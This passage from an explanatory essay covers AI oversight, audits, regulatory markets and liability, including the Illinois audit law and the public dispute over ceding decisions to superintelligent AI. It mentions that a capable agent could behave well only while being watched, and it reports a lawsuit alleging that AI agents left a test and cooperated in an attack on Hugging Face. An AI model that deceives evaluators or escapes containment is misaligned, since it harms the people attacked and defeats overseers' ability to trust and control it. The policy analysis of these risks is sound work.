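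Finally, the bank can give an agent more authority as evidence accumulates. It could let the agent recommend decisions at first, then close small alerts, and later larger ones. To support a claim that the agent wrongly closes fewer than one alert in a thousand, analysts would have to check 3,000 decisions without finding a mistake, which would take 12 weeks at 50 a day. The Claude releases in Han's experiment came about two months apart on average, so the bank might have a new model to test before it had finished testing the old one.

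A good record with small alerts may also be weak evidence of how the agent will handle large ones, where criminals have more reason to study and deceive it. If Cohen and his co-authors are right, a sufficiently capable agent could behave well for as long as people were deciding whether to trust it. Expanding an agent's authority gradually is therefore safest when even the highest level has a firm limit on the damage the agent can do.

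Competition makes all of these arrangements harder to maintain. A company that holds payments for a day may lose customers to one that pays at once, and a bank that waits 12 weeks may fall behind one that waits two. This adds to firms' existing incentive to skip checks. A legal minimum that binds every competitor would reduce the competitive pressure, though firms could still move the work to a country without one.

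Some of the benefits lost by limiting an AI system to what people can check will not be recovered. That loss is easiest to justify when a mistake would be catastrophic and people can manage without the system. It is much harder to justify when a patient will die without treatment, because refusing the system's recommendation is also irreversible. The doctor should compare the recommendation with the other available treatments, whose benefits may be just as uncertain.

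### The dispute over handing decisions to superintelligent AI

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to systems far more intelligent than they are. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed people familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions. They said a consensus had formed among some employees that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should do so if it was safe.

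The argument for giving AI systems powers that people can't check resembles the case for driverless cars. If AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide would lead to deaths. Mills quoted Amodei as saying in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But Mills also reported Amodei's view that people would want to stay in charge of many decisions even if they decided less well, and Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

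Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that people should have agency over the future, but neither named Anthropic.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports him saying that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, even if giving it power would be more efficient. He accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of using phrases about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times,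 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks on the subject. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

The companies' public positions are closer than the argument suggests. They all sell systems that do more and more work without approval, and their leaders all say people should stay in control. The reported consensus inside Anthropic is harder to assess because the sources are unnamed and it concerns only some employees.

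Amodei's distinction is useful but often hard to apply. An agent that divides scarce housing among families completes a task, but it also decides whose needs matter most. A city could keep that choice by setting the priorities itself and letting the agent match families to homes, but if the priorities were vague, the agent would end up setting them. People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that finance, politics and science will become too complicated for anyone to understand.

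Evidence can settle only part of this dispute. A long record of safe driving could justify letting a car choose its own speed, but a city could not use that record to decide how to divide a street between cars and buses, because residents disagree about what the street is for.

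## Who should do the checking, and who should pay when it fails?

A limit on an AI agent's powers is useful only if someone can find out whether the company keeps to it. The company is in the best position to know, because it has the model, the computers to run it and most of the people who understand it. A regulator often has little more than documents the company wrote.

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, say AI regulation has a technical deficit. Canada's safety rules for soft toys specify how quickly the fabric may catch fire and how far the flame may travel in seven seconds. No Western AI law is that exact about what makes a model "fair" or "robust". Governments hope standards bodies will supply the detail, but ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, mostly requires a business to set its own objectives and record how it pursues them.

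Hadfield and Clark also describe a democratic deficit. The people who write technical standards mostly work for the companies that will use them, and they make choices about fairness that voters would normally expect lawmakers or courts to make. The public usually has to pay to read the standards. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on fourteen AI standards.

China has gone further in setting numerical thresholds. One of its standards requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Anyone with the questions can check whether a model complies. But a model could answer 25 out of 500 forbidden questions and still pass, and the standard counts a rude answer the same as a recipe for a weapon.

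### Public evaluators

A government can employ its own experts to test models. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023 to provide evaluations that are accountable to the public. It has tested many leading models, but developers do not have to submit their models for testing. In July 2024 the government said it wanted to give the institute a basis in law.

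The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the British institute lacks. It can demand documents, impose fines, and evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Such access could close much of the audit gap for the models the office chooses to examine, but it still needs people who know what to look for.

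Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can hire enough top engineers, since companies pay them more. Public employees also have less incentive to invent new ways of testing. The British institute's record suggests that governments can do useful evaluations, though it doesn't show that they can keep up with every new model.

Public evaluators can also lose their powers when a government changes. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to notify the government during training and share the results of safety tests. The Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. A government that wants its own AI industry to beat foreign rivals may also be reluctant to act on bad results. Still, a public evaluator has a large advantage over a private one because it does not depend on the developer for its income.

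### What the Illinois law requires

Illinois chose private auditors. On 6 July 2026 its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the first state law to require annual independent audits of leading AI developers. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The audits start in 2028.

Each of these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework, published the required reports and sent summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety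 have enough authority.

The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It can require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An auditor can confirm from records that a company ran the tests it promised, without examining the model's weights. The Act therefore may not give auditors the access they would need to look for hidden objectives. The audit requirement also covers only the Act's section on frameworks and reports. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so it is unclear whether auditors must check that a company reported every incident.

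Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works. That is true of the procedures, but good procedures do not guarantee a safe model. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, made this point in Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). A company could follow its framework fully, and an auditor could confirm that it had, while the model remained dangerous.

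TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. An auditor can avoid most of these judgments by checking only whether the company kept its promises, but then the audit has the weakness Wisor describes. To judge whether the promises were good enough, auditors would need an agreed standard.

The law may also encourage vague promises, because the state can fine a developer that breaks a specific pledge, such as one to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. It is much harder to prove that a developer broke a pledge to "consider appropriate testing".

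Illinois's fines are small for companies of this size. They are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). By comparison, a company with yearly revenue of $10 billion could owe the EU up to $300 million for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. In Illinois, bad publicity will probably matter more than the fine. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

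Audits also go out of date. TechSpective's *Why AI Will Humble Regulators* points out that after an auditor certifies one configuration of a system, the developer may update the model, change its instructions or give it new tools. Models are improving so quickly that a year between audits is a long time.

### When the company pays its auditor

Under the Illinois Act, developers will choose and pay their own auditors. The Act forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. But an auditor who writes a damaging report may lose next year's contract. Because the law covers so few companies, one client could account for a large part of the auditor's business.

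Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. Hadfield and Clark note that the agencies had no formal government oversight and that the law protected them from liability for their mistakes.

Illinois could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself. The Act already makes developers share the cost of administering it, so the state could collect audit fees in the same way and pay the auditors. Developers would still fund the audits but could no longer reward a lenient auditor with more work. The state would need enough expertise to choose auditors well, but less than it would need to audit every model itself.

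### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark would give private firms more power than auditors have, and put those firms under closer government control. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be one of the regulated companies. Their scheme has five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods can achieve it.
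3. Every company in the industry must hire a licensed regulator, but can choose which one and switch later.
4. The private regulator sets technical requirements, monitors the company and can fine it.
5. The government measures the results and can restrict, suspend or revoke the regulator's licence.

A private regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from every car it covers and use machine learning to detect risky behaviour. A rival regulator might find a cheaper method that works equally well and win its customers. Hadfield and Clark hope the prospect of profit would attract investors and engineers to safety testing, as it already attracts them to building AI.

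The same private regulator could work in many countries. One country might license a firm that checks facial recognition software by auditing its training data, while another might accept only firms that test the software's results. A software company could hire a regulator licensed in both countries, and neither country would have to adopt the other's rules.

Private regulators are supposed to compete on price and convenience while the licence keeps safety at the required level. This works only if the government can measure safety. If it can't, companies will prefer whichever regulator asks least of them, and competition will lower standards.

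Governments can judge a regulator by counting car accidents, but they cannot wait for biological attacks to find out which regulator did a bad job. For that risk, Hadfield and Clark propose that an expert panel judge whether a testing firm's work "warrants high confidence" that a model resists misuse. The panel would need the expertise to evaluate testing methods, which governments were already short of, though it would have fewer firms to examine. It could also give each applicant a model that researchers had deliberately trained to have a weakness, and see which applicants found the weakness.

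Hadfield and Clark recognise the risk of capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Their main safeguard is a credible threat to revoke regulators' licences. Governments could also limit each regulator's market share and make it easy for companies to switch regulators. Regulators would also have a commercial reason to expose rivals who cheat. In an industry of 1,000 companies, the government might have to supervise only five or ten regulators.

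Those safeguards are weakest for the most capable models. Hadfield and Clark admit that an industry with two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators. A private regulator with only one large client would also find it hard to refuse that client's demands.

The government would still have to pay for good supervision. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft before two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Hadfield and Clark describe the FAA's oversight as grossly underfunded and say government inspectors had warned about it repeatedly before the crashes.

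| Checker | Who pays | Power over the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Tests models by agreement | A developer can refuse |
| EU AI Office | Taxpayers | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | Limited staff and expertise |
| Illinois auditor | The developer | Can see necessary records and must report deviations | Mostly compares the developer with its own promises |
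| Licensed private regulator | The developer | Could set requirements and impose fines | May become lenient if the government cannot measure results |

### How liability changes the decision to check

All of these checkers will miss some failures. Liability makes companies pay for the resulting harm, and expecting to pay gives them a reason to be more careful.

The firm that writes control software for town water pumps skipped a $6,000 check that would have prevented an average of $7,000 of damage, because it would have paid for only a tenth of that damage. It would have run the check if it had been liable for the full amount.

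But the firm will pay for all the damage only if the town always wins in court. If the town wins a share q of its cases, the check saves the firm an average of q × $7,000, which exceeds the check's $6,000 cost only if q is above about 86%. If the town won only half its cases, courts would have to award about 1.7 times the damage to make the check worthwhile for the firm.

The Illinois Act does not give victims a new right to sue, but it leaves their existing legal remedies in place. Victims might be able to use a published audit report as evidence that a company knew about a problem.

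### Proving fault when nobody can explain the error

To win a negligence case, a victim must normally show that the company failed to take reasonable care. If a bolt breaks in a machine, an engineer can often work out why and say whether a careful manufacturer would have prevented it. Htin points out that even the developer of a deep learning system may be unable to reconstruct what went wrong. Courts may then infer carelessness from the accident itself, which gives other companies little guidance on what to do differently.

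Htin would shift the burden of proof to the developer when an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain. The court would presume negligence unless the developer showed that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. The developer can usually prevent the harm more cheaply than thousands of separate users can. Texas already protects developers who follow the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency.

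This defence could be too easy to meet. Htin accepts both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as suitable standards, but Hadfield and Clark show that neither sets technical performance requirements. A developer that tested its system badly could therefore defeat the presumption by keeping good records. Courts could instead require test results relevant to the failure, such as how often a medical system missed tumours of the kind that killed the patient.

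Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, so the victim doesn't have to find the engineer's mistake. Htin objects that this would discourage innovation and could make developers pay for every misuse of software they had given away. The objection is stronger for a volunteer who publishes a free model than for a company that profits from selling an agent for a particular job.

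Under strict liability, a court must also still decide whether the system caused the harm. When a cancer patient dies after taking an unfamiliar drug combination, nobody may ever know whether the system caused the death. A court can presume that it did, but it will then sometimes make a company pay for a death that nobody could have prevented.

### The gap in EU law and the California suit

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew in February 2025, would have made it easier for victims in the EU to get evidence and prove fault. A new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, provides some of the same help. It requires companies to disclose evidence in some cases. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm, provided the victim shows that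 this is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

That directive mainly covers injury, damaged property and lost data. It would help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program, but not an applicant wrongly refused a loan by a bank's AI system. The applicant would need other laws, such as those on discrimination or data protection.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

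This argument may let California avoid the hardest problem of proof, which is explaining what happened inside the model. The state could instead show that a careful company would have expected agents to try to leave the test and would have contained them better. Engineers can examine network permissions and alarms without understanding a neural network. OpenAI could reply that nobody foresaw hundreds of agents cooperating in an attack, but that defence will be harder for any company to use next time because the attack is now public.

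### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The person who takes the blame similarly protects the technology and the company behind it.

The safety driver in the fatal Uber crash is a common example of blame falling on the human overseer. The driver was streaming a television show, so the blame had some basis. But Uber had given the driver the job of watching a car that usually drove itself, and people are bad at staying alert in such jobs. Charging only the driver gives a company little reason to design the job better.

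Htin describes a similar trap for social workers who use software to predict risks to children. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child dies, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates against a family. The safest choice for the social worker may be whichever one is better documented.

To prevent this, Htin would treat an organisation as negligent if it put a person in charge of a system without designing a role that a person could perform. A hospital would have to train doctors on the system's failures as well as its normal use, and a court could ask whether they had enough time and information to intervene. A doctor who ignored a clear warning could still be at fault, but the hospital could not defend itself merely by pointing to the doctor's signature.

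### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurers can turn the distant threat of a lawsuit into a yearly bill. If an insurer charges a hospital $40,000 less because it tests its overseers, and the tests cost $25,000, the hospital saves money by running them. Insurers also see claims from many companies, so they can notice a repeated failure that each company treated as an isolated accident.

Insurance works only if insurers know enough to set sensible prices. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that some policies have excluded generative AI since January 2026, which leaves companies to pay from their own funds. A company worth $1 billion cannot pay for $10 billion of harm, so the threat of liability stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company owns. Governments could require developers to buy a minimum amount of cover, or could help insurers share very large losses. But a company has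 less reason to be careful if its insurer covers all the harm without doing any checks.

### How much a promise of human oversight must cost

A hospital might hire a firm that reads scans with AI and promises that a skilled radiologist checks every report. The hospital can confirm that the radiologist exists, but it can't easily tell whether the radiologist would catch a mistake. The firm could make its promise more believable by agreeing to pay a fixed sum whenever a mistake gets through, because a firm whose radiologist signs everything would have to pay more often than one with a good radiologist.

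*Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, whose author runs a compliance firm, models how large that sum has to be. It concerns damages that two parties agree in a contract, not fines from a regulator. For the promise to compensate the hospital fully on average, the payment must be at least this multiple of the loss:

1 / (θ × (1 − s))

Here θ is the basic chance that the hospital can prove an error, and s is the share of that chance it loses because the systems that produce and check the work use the same underlying AI model and make the same mistakes. If θ is 0.85 and s is 0.4, the hospital can prove only 51% of errors, so the payment must be about 1.96 times the loss, or $196,000 on a loss of $100,000. If the systems shared no errors, $118,000 would be enough.

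The firm must be able to afford the payment, and a court must be willing to enforce it. American courts generally limit agreed damages to a reasonable estimate of the loss. Since a 2015 UK Supreme Court ruling, English courts can enforce a larger sum unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. In one later case, they upheld a default interest rate four times the normal one.

The paper asks what would happen if English courts accepted the upkeep of human skill as a legitimate interest. It assumes that they would do so only in cases where the promised payment was large enough to make the promise credible. But the size of a credible payment depends on what people expect courts to enforce, so the argument runs in a circle:

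next expected multiple = 1 + 3 × F(m)

where m is the multiple people expect now, and F(m) is the share of cases in which that multiple is high enough. The 3 comes from the case about interest rates, since 1 + 3 = 4.

| Multiple people expect now | Share of cases where it is enough | Next expected multiple | The one after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1% | 1.03 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 77% | 3.3 | 4 |

In the paper's example, the tipping point is about 1.77. Below it, expectations fall until courts enforce only ordinary compensation, which is never enough to make the promise credible because no hospital can prove every error. Above it, expectations rise until courts enforce payments of four times the loss. Withdrawing insurance for long enough could push the market below the tipping point, and restoring the insurance later would not reverse the fall.

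These results depend on strong assumptions:

- Contracts always specify the largest payment the law might allow.
- A court enforces either the whole payment or ordinary compensation, and nothing in between.
- A court recognises the interest in human skill only where the promise would be credible.
- Cases differ in how easy errors are to prove, but proof is never certain.

The paper's author knows of no court that has ruled on whether maintaining human skill is a legitimate interest, and one ruling against this would undermine the model for that country. The author chose the numbers to fit legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from data. Lean has checked part of the mathematics, but that doesn't show whether judges reason this way. Firms might also avoid the problem by writing the payment as a price adjustment, which English courts do not review as a penalty.

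The formula is useful even if the predictions about courts are wrong. Raising θ from 0.85 to 0.95, for example by keeping better logs, would reduce the necessary payment from 1.96 to 1.75 times the loss. Using a different underlying model for the check could reduce it further.

The hospital could also show that its oversight is real by testing the radiologist with planted errors, which would provide evidence before a patient came to harm. The paper therefore goes too far in assuming that a firm can prove this only by promising to pay. The promise would still matter for kinds of error nobody had thought to plant.
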